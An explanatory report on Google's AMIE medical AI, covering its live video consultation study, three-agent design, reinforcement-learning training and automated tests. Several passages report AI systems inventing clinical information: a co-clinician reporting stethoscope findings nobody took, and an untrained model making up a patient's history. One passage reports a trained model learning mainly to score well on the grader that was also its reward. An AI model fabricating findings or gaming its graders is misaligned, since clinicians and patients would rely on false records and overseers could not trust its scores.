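# Google's AMIE medical AI in live video consultations

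## What AMIE is and what Google announced in August 2026

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental medical AI system from Google Research and Google DeepMind. It interviews patients about their symptoms, identifies conditions that could explain them, and proposes tests and treatment. Its best-known versions used text chat. On 11 August 2026, Google presented a version that works over live video calls. It processes video and audio of the patient, answers aloud, and can guide the patient through parts of a physical examination, such as moving a sore shoulder or pressing on the belly.

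*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) announced a new version of AMIE, called AMIE (Video), as the first AI system to show "expert-level performance" in live clinical video consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized study behind this claim. Each of 100 invented cases was run three times, once with AMIE (Video), once with AMIE (Text), which uses only text chat, and once with a human doctor on a video call. A separate panel of 20 physicians scored the 300 consultations and rated AMIE (Video) on par with the doctors or better at taking the patient's history, diagnosis, planning tests and treatment, and physical observation and examination.

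Every patient in the study was an actor. Palepu and Schaekermann write that studies with real patients are needed "before any conclusions about real-world utility can be drawn".

The experts in "expert-level" were US board-certified primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors whom patients usually see first. The claim is that AMIE (Video) matched qualified generalists, and it doesn't extend to cardiologists or neurologists in their own fields. Google's announcement mentions 30 of these physicians, but only ten saw patients, while the other 20 did the scoring. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work.

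### How to examine a doctor, or a machine

AMIE runs on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. They can use what they learn to answer questions and hold a conversation. The newer versions of AMIE use Google's Gemini models, which also take in images, sound and video.

A doctor who hears that a patient has chest pain considers several explanations, such as a heart attack, acid reflux or a pulled muscle, and each further answer from the patient makes some more likely and others less so. The ranked list of candidates is called a differential diagnosis. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, stress that real diagnosis is a back-and-forth process of this kind, whereas earlier research mostly tested whether a machine could output the right answer.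 In the AMIE studies, both the system and the doctors submit a differential diagnosis after each consultation, so researchers can count how often the correct condition comes first (top-1 accuracy) or among the first three (top-3 accuracy).

That only works if somebody knows the correct condition, which with real patients can take months to establish and sometimes never becomes clear. Patient actors avoid this problem because they play a written scenario with a known diagnosis. The actor learns the patient's symptoms, medical history and worries, as well as how to move and where to wince. In the August study, each scenario came with its true diagnosis, some plausible alternatives, the appropriate tests and treatment, and a 20-point checklist for scoring. Actors can also bring the same case to a doctor and to a machine, so that neither gets easier patients. However, the illness has to be one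 that a healthy person can act. Nagda and colleagues left out skin conditions because an actor can't produce a rash.

Medical schools have long tested students with patient actors in the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Each student sees a series of actors, and examiners score each encounter against set criteria. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* that medical schools and licensing bodies around the world use the format. One reason to use actors is that written exams don't reliably predict how well someone will handle a patient. Nagda and colleagues point to a similar gap between AI systems' scores on exam questions and their performance in interactive clinical settings.

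So an OSCE is a much better test of a medical AI than a multiple-choice paper, but it doesn't measure how the advice affects patients' health. A high score means that physicians thought the consultation went well and that the diagnosis matched the script.

### AMIE before video

AMIE's developers have used the OSCE format since their first large comparison with doctors, which *Nature* published in April 2025. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on medical exam questions, summaries of clinical notes and tens of thousands of transcripts of real visits. Recorded visits cover only some of the illnesses a doctor might meet, and the transcripts are full of slang, interruptions and half-sentences, so the team also had the model simulate consultations, playing the doctor, the patient and a critic who commented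 on the doctor's performance. The team then trained the model on the improved conversations and repeated the cycle.

The researchers then compared AMIE with 20 PCPs on 159 scenarios, all by text chat. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The more informative finding, to anyone wondering what AMIE was actually better at, comes from a follow-up analysis. The team gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and had it draw up differential diagnoses from those. The lists were about as accurate as the ones it drew up from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors' lists. It seems that AMIE was no better than the doctors at getting information out of a patient, and that its advantage lay in what it made of the information afterwards. (An automated rater scored this particular comparison, though its scores tracked the specialists' fairly well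 elsewhere in the study.)

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Saab and colleagues enabled AMIE to interpret pictures and documents. Their version could ask for a photograph when a patient mentioned a rash, and for another from a different angle if the first wasn't good enough. It could also read laboratory reports and electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In 105 scenarios, again conducted by chat with patient actors, specialists rated it above PCPs on 7 of 9 measures of how well each handled pictures and documents.

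Both of these studies covered only one visit per patient, but much of a general doctor's work comes later, such as adjusting a drug that isn't helping, reading test results or deciding to wait. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 PCPs over three visits with each of 100 fictional patients. Both AMIE and the doctors could consult clinical guidelines. Overall, AMIE's management plans were non-inferior to the doctors', a statistical term meaning "not meaningfully worse". The widest gap was in precision. After the first visit, specialists judged the treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of AMIE's cases and 62% of the doctors'. A precise plan might name the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days instead of just calling for an antibiotic. The specialists also judged AMIE's treatments appropriate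 more often, at 87% against 66%.

"AMIE" is closer to the name of a research programme than of a single piece of software, because its versions are built differently. Tu and colleagues trained a model specifically for medical dialogue. Saab and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, and added software that steered the conversation from history-taking to diagnosis to follow-up questions. AMIE (Video) uses two later models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, divided among three agents, one that speaks, one that plans and one that watches. A good result for one version is a reason to expect good results from the next, but each version needs to be tested separately.

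### What text chat leaves out

All three of these studies took place in a chat window, and that affected both sides of the comparison.

Physicians usually write to patients about things like prescription refills and test results, and they rarely conduct a whole first consultation by typing back and forth in real time. Tu and colleagues gave their primary care physicians two practice sessions and no formal training. They warned that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice", and that the absence of voice and body language may have put the clinicians at an unfair disadvantage. They also noted that AMIE wrote much longer replies, which may have seemed more caring. A sceptic could fairly say that the early studies made doctors work in a chatbot's format. Moving to video partly addresses this, since doctors already hold consultations by video.

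A text chat hides most of what a doctor notices without asking, such as a limp, fast breathing, a wince on sitting down, or a tone of voice that suggests the patient is not as fine as they say. In text, neither a doctor nor an AI learns of these signs unless the patient notices them, thinks they are relevant and finds words for them. Patients often struggle to do this. Someone who has been short of breath for a month, for example, may have stopped noticing. Nagda and colleagues give another example, in which a patient names one medicine while holding up the bottle of a different one. The contradiction is visible on a video call, but a chat transcript would contain only the wrong name.

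Saab and colleagues' version allowed patients to send photographs, which help with a rash but do little for a tremor or a cough. Photographs also don't allow a guided examination, in which the patient performs movements or checks as instructed while the other party watches. AMIE (Video) can run guided examinations such as the pronator drift test, in which the patient holds both arms straight out, palms up, with eyes closed. If one arm sinks and turns inward, this can be a sign of weakness from a stroke or another problem in the brain. The examiner has to watch the arms for several seconds, and the patient may not notice if one moves.

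Other patients struggle to describe symptoms in writing at all. Palepu and Schaekermann mention people with limited digital or health literacy. There is some direct evidence of this problem. When Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on simulated patients with different personalities and backgrounds, it performed well with most of them, but its diagnoses were less accurate, as one would expect, when the patient had low English literacy. The simulated patients were language models, so the size of the effect in real people is unknown.

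AMIE developers Saab and Freyberg (2025) wrote in *AMIE gains vision* that chat limits non-verbal cues, visual assessment and guided examination. They named live audio and video as important future work.

It isn't clear how much video should improve diagnosis. Tu and colleagues cite a belief that, in some settings, doctors reach 60–80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone, and text can convey a history reasonably well. If that's right, a system that already does well by text has limited room to improve its diagnoses by watching the patient, and video might mainly benefit the examination and the patient's experience of the conversation. Even with video, nobody can feel for an enlarged spleen or look at the back of an eye through a screen.

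### Research system, not product

Nagda and colleagues state that AMIE (Video) "is not ready for real-world clinical deployment". Palepu (2026) writes in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that it "remains a research system".

The team has not released the code or the weights, citing the danger of people using such a system for medical purposes with nobody monitoring it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The team has also withheld the recordings of the patient actors, for privacy. These are reasonable grounds, but outside researchers can't run AMIE (Video) on cases of their own choosing, or watch the 300 consultations and rescore them. They can try to build something similar from the published description, but they have to rely on Google's account of the comparison with doctors.

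A finished system would also face legal limits. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) point out that diagnosing an individual patient and planning their treatment are regulated activities that licensed professionals must review and approve. They described a variant of AMIE that takes the patient's history and writes a summary for a supervising physician, without giving individual medical advice.

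Google does not appear to have released any version of AMIE since the August announcement, but clinical research around it has continued. On 8 October 2026, Schaekermann (2026) reported in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that *The Lancet* had published an evaluation of AMIE in a working primary care clinic. On 20 November, the Lebanese news site Libnanews, in *AMIE* (2026), still described AMIE as a system that physicians were studying under medical supervision and that had not been proven effective without it. Google is also running a nationwide randomized study of AI in virtual care with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. In Google's earlier feasibility study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients used a text version of AMIE. Google has so far reported no test of AMIE (Video) with real patients.

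## How AMIE conducts a live video consultation

On a video call, a patient who has just described a pain in the chest expects a reply within a few seconds. Working out what the pain might mean takes longer. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and on hard questions it usually does better if it writes out intermediate steps first, each of which costs time. Video makes this worse, because every extra second of footage is more for the model to process. Palepu and Schaekermann write that pauses in the conversation erode a patient's trust, and that a single agent can't currently reason deeply and also keep up with the conversation. (An agent, in this sense, is a language model with its own instructions, inputs and job.)

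Delays had mostly gone unnoticed in text chat, where people expect to wait while the other side types. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), the first account of the three-visit study, the part of AMIE that wrote treatment plans had up to a minute to respond. On a video call, most people would assume after a minute of silence that the connection had dropped.

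AMIE (Video) divides the work among three agents. One talks to the patient, while the other two reason and watch in the background and leave notes for it. In automated tests, the system took about three seconds on average to reply.

### Where the design comes from

The idea of separating conversation from reasoning predates AMIE (Video). *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) splits a conversational AI into a quick "Talker" and a slower "Reasoner", an analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The Talker converses with the user while the Reasoner makes plans, looks things up and infers the user's goals and difficulties. The Reasoner stores its conclusions in a shared memory, and the Talker reads whatever is there when it needs to speak.

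Christakopoulou and colleagues tested this design with a sleep coach. A user can chat about a bad night while the Reasoner is still working on a plan for the coming week. But the Talker may then be replying from old conclusions, with what they call "a delayed view of the world". They therefore let the Talker wait for the Reasoner to finish if the user asks for the complete plan, because the Talker can't produce a good one on its own.

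The text version of AMIE in the three-visit study had a similar division, with one agent for dialogue and another for treatment plans. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI co-clinician, which used a talking agent and a planning agent for video. AMIE (Video) adds a third agent for perception, and all three run asynchronously, so none has to wait for another to finish.

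### The three agents

The Talker is the only agent the patient hears. It listens while the patient speaks and replies aloud once it detects a long enough silence. It keeps listening during its reply and stops talking if the patient interrupts. Requiring a shorter silence makes replies faster, but it also makes the Talker more likely to interrupt a patient who is searching for a word.

For each reply, the Talker receives the full dialogue, the latest notes from the other two agents and the last five seconds of video. Nagda and colleagues limit the Talker to this short clip and very little computation to keep it fast. The clip is long enough to show a patient pointing to the left knee, but too short to compare how someone is sitting now with how they sat down at the start of the call.

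The Planner keeps a running record of the case, with a summary of the symptoms, a differential diagnosis, a management plan and a list of goals for the conversation, which the developers call milestones. A milestone can be a question to ask, such as exactly when the chest pain began, or a movement for the patient to perform. It can also be advice to give before the call ends, such as to seek urgent care if the shortness of breath gets worse. Each time the Planner runs, it reasons through the case in several steps and then adds, drops or reorders goals.

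The software also uses structured decoding, which forces the Planner's output into a fixed form. Palepu and colleagues had used it in the text version, whose planning agent inspired the Planner. They explained that instructions alone don't guarantee the expected structure, which is a problem when another component has to read the output.

New input from the patient triggers the Planner, but at most once per ten seconds of dialogue, because each run puts a heavy load on the models. A nine-minute call therefore allows at most 54 runs, and a patient may give several quick answers before the next run starts.

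The Perception agent's job is to list every clinically relevant sign it can see or hear, such as a wince, a slurred word or an unusually flat tone of voice. It reviews a longer stretch of video than the Talker does and adds to the same list throughout the call. Nagda and colleagues added this agent because the Talker, working quickly, sometimes overlooks such signs even when they fall within its five seconds of video. The Perception agent doesn't speak to the patient, so a sign on its list affects the conversation only if the Talker uses it.

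AMIE's live video system is built on Project Astra, Google's prototype of an AI assistant that can watch, listen and talk in real time. Shah and colleagues describe Astra as a framework for streaming data in both directions and coordinating agents. It provides the live connection, and the AMIE team supplied the medical part. According to Palepu and Schaekermann, the system still has intermittent technical faults that disrupt the conversation, and fixing some of them would require work on Astra itself.

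The published system uses two language models, Gemini 3 Flash from Google's faster line and Gemini 3.1 Pro from its more capable line. The Perception agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. A version of AMIE that used them might pick up more visual detail or respond faster, but nobody has published a test of one on video.

### A cough in the first minute

Nagda and colleagues illustrate the design with a patient who has a dry cough at the start of the call. To show how the three agents would handle the cough, this report adds the hypothetical details that he is 60 years old and has called because he sleeps badly.

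Twenty seconds into the call, the patient says he wakes up several times a night. He coughs twice mid-sentence, carries on, and then stops talking. After a short silence, the Talker asks how long this has been going on, which is a sensible question about his sleep but doesn't address the cough.

Meanwhile, the Perception agent is reviewing the same stretch of the call and adds a dry cough to its list. By the time the man has finished his next answer, the cough is outside the Talker's five-second window. The dialogue record isn't much help either, since he never mentioned a cough. Working alone, the Talker could easily lose the sign.

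The man's answer also triggers the Planner. People who sleep badly and cough may have asthma, acid reflux or heart failure, among other things, so the Planner adds these to the differential diagnosis. It also adds a goal to ask whether the cough gets worse when he lies down. The Talker may finish its questions about coffee, alcohol and working hours before asking this.

Three minutes in, the man mentions that he takes a tablet for his blood pressure. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, give some people a dry cough. In its next round, the Planner moves the cough to the top of the list and adds the tablet's name as something to find out. At its next turn, the Talker mentions the man's earlier coughing and asks what the tablet is called and whether the cough began after he started taking it.

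By then, almost three minutes have passed since the cough. Information about it has passed through the notes to the question, and could have been lost at any step. The Perception agent might have failed to detect the cough, the Planner might have ranked it below a dozen other goals, or the Talker might have ended the call before asking about it.

### When the notes are out of date

Because the Talker doesn't wait for the Planner, it sometimes speaks from notes that are out of date. Suppose the Planner's first goal is to find out when a patient's chest pain started, and she mentions while answering another question that it started last Tuesday. If the Talker replies before the Planner has crossed off the goal, it may still ask her when the pain started.

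The delay matters more when a patient reports a serious symptom than when it only leads to a repeated question. If a patient mentions at the end of a long answer that her left hand has gone numb, the differential diagnosis in the notes does not yet account for the numbness.

The Talker receives the whole dialogue up to the last sentence, so it has the patient's exact words, but the reasoning lags behind. Christakopoulou and colleagues argued that having the full dialogue keeps a fast agent's replies coherent even when its other information is old. They also warned that a fast agent "can sometimes answer easier questions than the ones asked", which in a medical consultation could mean a kind and fluent reply that doesn't address the patient's question.

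Nagda and colleagues limit the problem in three ways. They keep the Planner's goals broad, so few need to change from one sentence to the next. They instruct the Talker on how to handle notes that don't match what the patient has just said. And they have the other agents keep working while the Talker speaks, so a reply that takes eight seconds to say gives them eight seconds to catch up. I would expect this last measure to be the most dependable if replies always left enough time, but it helps least when they are short.

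As Nagda and colleagues describe the design, the Talker always answers promptly from the latest notes, whereas the sleep coach could make its Talker wait. Answering promptly is the right choice on most turns. But a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with her heart tablets would probably wait ten seconds for a better answer, and a human doctor might well ask for a moment to check.

### The written report

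After the call, AMIE can work more slowly because nobody is waiting for a reply. In the August study, AMIE and the doctors completed the same long questionnaire after every consultation. They had to list three to ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, along with anything they had seen or heard that influenced their reasoning. They also answered questions about tests, treatments, follow-up, and whether the patient needed to be seen in person. Other questions covered acceptable alternatives to the chosen plan, the plan's costs and side effects, and the outlook with and without treatment.

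AMIE writes several drafts of its answers and combines them into one. The method comes from the three-visit study, in which Palepu and colleagues had the planning agent produce four separate management plans, then refine and merge them. The drafts differ because a language model's output is partly random. One draft may include a blood test the others omit or make an assumption the others don't, and the merging step can consider them all. Running a model several times on the same problem is a common way to use more computation to improve answers, but it's too slow for live conversation.

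Top-1 and top-3 accuracy measure the differential diagnosis in the questionnaire, so they reflect how AMIE performs when it doesn't have to respond in real time. During the call, the patient hears the Talker, which uses whatever the Planner has produced by then. The questionnaire might therefore list the correct condition first even though the Talker told the patient that another was more likely.

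### What strict turn-taking rules out

Although the agents work in parallel, AMIE and the patient take turns speaking. Only the patient can interrupt, and the two can't talk over each other as people do. AMIE therefore can't make the small sounds doctors use to encourage a patient to keep talking.

The restriction matters most in a guided examination. If a patient doing the pronator drift test holds the palms down instead of up, a doctor on a video call can correct this at once. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE (Video) can't, because only the end of the patient's speech can prompt a reply. The correction has to wait for the next turn, by which time the patient may have lowered both arms. The Talker's short video window adds to the difficulty. If the patient performs a movement for ten seconds and then says "done", the Talker has video of the second half at most and must rely on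 the Perception agent's list for the rest.

In one consultation in the August study, a patient actor moved the left knee when the right one was the problem, and a physician who scored the recording remarked that AMIE hadn't noted it. It's at least as likely that AMIE failed to detect which knee had moved as that turn-taking was to blame, since AMIE could still have raised the mistake afterwards.

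Silences are awkward because AMIE has no face on the screen, so the patient sees and hears nothing while it prepares a reply. In interviews with seven of the patient actors, one said the silences made them worry that the connection had failed, and another said it was unclear whether the system had received or understood the answer. Some suggested that AMIE should show when it is still processing. A light or a spinning wheel would do this without any change to the agents.

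### Models that listen while they speak

A deeper fix is to replace turn-taking with full-duplex communication, in which both sides can send and receive at once, as on a telephone. Existing full-duplex speech models take in and produce sound continuously and can respond almost immediately, but they have less knowledge and weaker reasoning than large text models.

*KAME* (2025) describes a way to combine the two. A speech model starts answering immediately while a text model works on a better answer and sends it to the speech model as guidance. The speech model adjusts what it's saying as the guidance arrives. AMIE's Talker and Planner have a similar relationship, but KAME's developers trained the speech model to use the guidance, whereas AMIE's Talker relies only on its instructions.

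Such training needs examples that include guidance from a second model, but recordings of real conversations contain only what the people said. Developers can have a language model invent the guidance for every recording, but that becomes a bottleneck with large collections. *Learning Natural Conversational Behavior in Tandem Speech-to-Speech Models with Randomized Guidance* (2026) proposes a training method meant to avoid this, and tests it on KAME in two experiments. If the method works more widely, systems of this type could learn the timing of ordinary conversation from recordings of people.

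*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) goes further by changing the language model itself. Chat models handle a conversation as a single sequence of text, so they can't read new input while writing. The paper proposes training them on parallel streams, with separate ones for the user's input, the model's private reasoning and its output. Each stream can draw on the others. Such a model could in principle process input, reason and respond at the same time, and might not need a separate Planner.

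Nagda and colleagues cite both approaches as possible ways to move beyond their system's turn-taking. To guide an examination, though, the model would have to watch continuously as well as listen while speaking, and decide from the picture alone when to speak. It would also have to let slight wobbles of the arm pass, since a doctor who corrects every one is hard to work with.

### Practice on simulated patients

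The other proposed remedy is to use reinforcement learning to improve the content of the conversation rather than its timing. AMIE's three agents are coordinated through written instructions and have not been trained together on whole consultations. In reinforcement learning, roughly, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

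*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) applied this to medical consultations by text. It is named after residency, the years in which new doctors learn by treating patients under supervision. The team trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on more than 57,000 invented cases, with a second copy of the model playing the patient. A consultation could last up to 60 turns, and the model also had to submit a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes.

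The simulated patients don't volunteer everything the doctor needs to know. One of them, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips, started taking the blood pressure drug lisinopril two weeks ago. Under her script, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. Lisinopril is causing the swelling, so a doctor who doesn't ask may well diagnose an allergy to something else. In the published example, AMIE asked for the name and made the correct diagnosis. It told the patient only that a clinician would be with her shortly, but it submitted a management plan to stop the drug at once and send her to an emergency department.

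After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as the auto-rater and scores the result:

Reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each component runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect consultation earns 3 points. Penalties can subtract up to 3. Inventing clinical information subtracts 2 points, and recommending something that would be dangerous for the patient subtracts 3. A consultation also loses points if it runs over 30 turns, because without this penalty the model tended to go through as many symptoms as it could. The model attempts each case several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored better than the others.

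After training, the model asked more questions. On 200 new cases designed to mislead it, with patients who played down their symptoms or resisted advice, it reached a good diagnosis in 88% of cases, up from 81% before training. It missed warning signs of serious illness in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%, but underestimated urgency about as often as before. As Liévin and colleagues point out, these results mostly show that the model learned to do well on the automated scoring, which had also served as its reward during training.

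Better evidence comes from a blinded comparison of 97 pairs of consultations, in which physicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. Both models ran inside AMIE software that experts had already tuned for the untrained one, so the training produced improvements that careful instructions hadn't. In one case, a patient might have been having a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The untrained model asked one question, sent the patient to emergency care, and then made up a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked about the patient's actual risk factors without much delay.

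On AgentClinic, an outside test of diagnosis through dialogue, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points on one set of cases and 6.5 on another, but neither gain was statistically significant. Cancer specialists who reviewed other consultations complained that the model often asked several questions in one turn. This would be a bigger problem in a spoken consultation, where the patient can't scroll back to reread the questions.

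Nagda and colleagues suggest that their simulated consultations and scoring criteria could be used to train AMIE (Video). The simulations have sound but no picture, so captions describe the simulated patient's actions, such as wincing or pressing on the belly. A model could learn from them when to ask for an examination, but it would need to see patients to learn to judge their movements. The team mentions computer-generated video of patients as one possible source.

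## Automated tests of what AMIE sees, hears and says

During development of AMIE (Video), its developers needed to know whether each change had made the system better or worse. A study with actors and physicians is far too slow for that, so Nagda and colleagues built two automated tests. One shows AMIE a short clip and evaluates a single reply, and the other has it hold a whole consultation with a simulated patient. A language model scores both tests.

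### What a doctor can examine through a webcam

Family doctors and internists first compiled a list of what a competent clinician could pick up on a video call, drawing on a textbook, a telehealth reference guide, published work on remote examinations and the University of Washington's standards for physical examination. The resulting taxonomy has 14 areas. Half are body systems, such as the belly or the muscles and joints. Others cover the patient's manner, visible pain and the call itself, because a doctor who can't see a sore knee should ask the patient to move the camera.

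The clinicians also rated how well each sign or examination works over ordinary video, on four levels.

| Feasibility over video | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The patient points to the sore spot | Name the right body part, on the right side |
| Moderate | The patient presses on their own belly, as instructed | Guide the patient safely and admit any doubt about the result |
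| Low | Pain when the patient suddenly lets go after pressing on the belly | Be cautious and usually leave the check to someone in the room |
| Not feasible | Listening to the lungs with a stethoscope | Admit that nobody has checked, and recommend an examination in person if it matters |

The bottom row is worth testing because Shah and colleagues found that the AI co-clinician sometimes reported stethoscope findings when nobody had used a stethoscope. They call this "contextual completion", meaning that the model fills in whatever finding would fit the case. Crackling lungs are plausible in a patient with a fever and a cough, so a report of crackles would look right to a doctor who read it later.

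The taxonomy also contains warnings about signs that are easy to misread. Whether someone looks pale depends on the lighting and their skin colour. A patient who avoids eye contact may be anxious, but may also be autistic or come from a culture where people look at doctors less directly.

Some signs that a camera would show clearly can't be acted. An actor can limp, for example, but can't produce a lump on the eyelid. The August study with physicians used only signs that actors can portray. For the rest, the automated tests are the only published evidence on AMIE (Video).

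### Five hundred clips

The clip test has 500 items. For signs that people can act, Gemini 3 Flash drafted short scenes, each leading up to a moment when AMIE has to reply. A language model and human clinicians rejected scenes that nobody could act, and 24 team members performed the rest, producing 217 clips. The other 283 come from videos of real patients on YouTube and Reddit. The team extracted the seconds in which the sign appears and, where necessary, added conversation that didn't give the answer away. For example, they added a synthetic voice asking, "Doctor, what do you notice?" to a video of a red eye.

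Each clip has its own grading instructions. For example, if a patient raises their right hand and asks what they are showing, a good answer names both the hand and the side. Clinicians refined the instructions for 200 of the clips, and the others went through automated review. Each version of AMIE answered every clip four times, and an auto-rater, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The percentages below are averages of those scores, so they include partial credit.

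The Talker alone scored 42%, adding the Perception agent raised that to 58%, and the full system scored 59%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from having a slower model analyze the video for longer. The difference was largest for things that a doctor would notice by looking carefully. The score rose from 33% to 88% on swollen or misshapen bellies and from 56% to 91% on eyelid problems.

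AMIE scored highest, at 88%, on pain behaviour such as wincing or holding a limb stiffly. It scored 75% on skin and 70% on muscles and joints. The skin result is useful because the study with actors left out skin conditions. AMIE scored much lower on the setup of the call (46%) and on communication and behaviour (44%), and lower still on three narrower groups.

The lowest score was 3%, for nystagmus, a rapid and involuntary jerking or swinging of the eyes. When someone suddenly becomes dizzy, the pattern of these movements helps a doctor tell an inner-ear disorder, which usually passes, from a stroke at the back of the brain, which can feel much the same to the patient. Multiple sclerosis, alcohol and some epilepsy drugs can also cause nystagmus, and some people have had it since infancy.

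AMIE scored 24% on tremor. Doctors want to know when a hand shakes as well as whether it does, because the timing helps identify the cause. A hand that shakes while it lies in the patient's lap suggests Parkinson's disease. Shaking that starts when the patient reaches for a cup more often has another cause, such as an overactive thyroid, a drug side effect, or essential tremor, a common condition that often runs in families.

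Affect is the emotion that a person shows in their face, voice and gestures. AMIE scored 29% on judging a patient's affect and whether it fits their mood. A flat voice and an unmoving face can be signs of depression, schizophrenia or Parkinson's, which stiffens the facial muscles. A mismatch can matter too, so a good doctor will not be reassured when a patient smiles while describing how hopeless everything seems.

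Nagda and colleagues describe these weak points as subtle or high-frequency signs. The speed of the movements could explain part of the problem. A Parkinson's tremor usually repeats four to six times a second, so a model that processed only one or two frames per second would capture the hand in slightly different positions and might mistake the tremor for fidgeting. Speed can't explain the result for affect, since a flat expression stays on the screen for the whole call.

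It is hard to judge how bad a score of 59% is because the team reports no physicians' scores on the same clips, and a doctor watching a grainy video might miss nystagmus too. Some clips are also rather artificial, such as one in which the patient says that it hurts "right here" and asks what the body part is called. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the 500 clips into many narrow groups, so some group scores probably come from only a few videos.

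Still, Palepu and Schaekermann understate the problem when they write that the automated tests revealed "occasional perceptual and reasoning errors". AMIE failed on nystagmus nearly every time. The comparison with physicians was unlikely to expose this, because actors can portray tremor and flat affect but can't normally make their eyes jerk on request.

### Whole conversations with a simulated patient

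The second test uses 20 scenarios from Google's earlier video study, in which physicians did better than the AI co-clinician. Gemini 3 Flash plays the patient and answers AMIE's questions aloud. An auto-rater then scores the conversation against a checklist for that case. The checklist includes history-taking, treatment and whether AMIE asked about warning signs.

The full system scored 87%, and the Talker alone scored 71%. Nagda and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the Planner, which had made almost no difference to the overall score on the clips.

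The two results are consistent because the tests require different things. A clip comes with a fixed conversation and requires one reply. If the patient is pointing at her left shoulder, AMIE has to recognise the left shoulder, but it has nothing to plan. In a consultation about stomach pain, AMIE has to find out where the pain is, what makes it worse, which drugs the patient takes and whether she has vomited blood. It can ask these questions in almost any order, and the Planner mostly keeps track of which ones remain, so that AMIE doesn't forget one when the patient starts talking about her job.

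Shah and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed the planning agent from the AI co-clinician. The people playing the patients reported that consultations became quicker and that the system tended to leave most of the diagnostic work to an in-person doctor's visit. A single good reply followed by "please see your doctor" might score well on a clip, but it would lose most of the points on a checklist for the whole case.

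The Planner seemed to help with some clips. Nagda and colleagues credit it with raising scores from 32% to 54% on loss of balance and unsteady walking, and from 50% to 65% on restricted joints. A good answer to these clips might propose a next step, such as watching the patient walk again. Yet the overall score rose by only one point, which is puzzling given the size of these gains. Either the Planner made answers worse elsewhere, or these figures compare the full system with the Talker alone, in which case the Perception agent accounts for some of the gains.

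The simulations also provided a measurement of delay. AMIE (Video) took 2.6 seconds on average to reply, while the AI co-clinician's architecture, which ran its agents one after the other, took 21.4 seconds. For a fair comparison, the team had moved the older architecture from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, so the newer system's lead doesn't simply come from a newer Talker model. Nagda and colleagues put it down to letting the agents work in parallel. (The change of model also means that the actors in the earlier study didn't necessarily wait 21 seconds.)

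A 2.6-second delay is still long for ordinary conversation, where people usually leave well under a second between turns. This is an average, so some delays were longer.

### How far to trust the scores

The captions that replace video in these simulations can make AMIE's task much easier. Palepu and Schaekermann give the example of a patient with Parkinson's disease, whom AMIE asks for a handwriting sample. The simulator responds with the caption "holding up paper to camera showing cramped, tiny script". Small handwriting is a well-known sign of Parkinson's, and the caption spares AMIE the hard part of looking at a sheet of paper in front of a webcam and recognising that the size of the letters matters.

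The captions test whether AMIE asks for the handwriting and what it does with the answer. But they give the Perception agent nothing to watch, so the 87% doesn't measure how well AMIE sees or show how much that agent contributes to a real consultation. A few months earlier, Shah and colleagues at Google had made the same objection to other people's tests. They wrote that text-based evaluations "can overestimate performance by supplying these cues in narrative form", and built their study around live video for that reason.

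Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Flash acts as both the patient and the grader, and AMIE (Video) runs partly on the same model. If the model tends to overlook a certain question, AMIE may fail to ask it and the grader may miss the omission. The simulated patient may also answer in tidy sentences that another copy of the model handles well, whereas real patients digress, contradict themselves and mishear. The written checklists reduce the problem because the grader has to look for specific things rather than give a general impression.

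The developers also used these simulations to improve AMIE's instructions, concentrating on speed, history-taking and physical examination, so its 87% score came from material that had already shaped the system. The August study avoided this problem by using 100 different scenarios.

The earlier video study offers a rough check on how lenient the automated scores are. In that study, resident doctors played the patients in the same 20 scenarios and did the scoring themselves. The AI co-clinician earned 69% of the points on the case checklists, and 25% without its planning agent. In the automated test, AMIE's Talker earned 71% with no help from the other agents. Some of the difference between 25% and 71% must come from the newer model and better instructions. But a good score is also easier to get from a cooperative simulator that describes visible signs, such as wincing, in writing, and I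 don't see a way to separate the two effects from the published totals. In both studies, planning helped a great deal.

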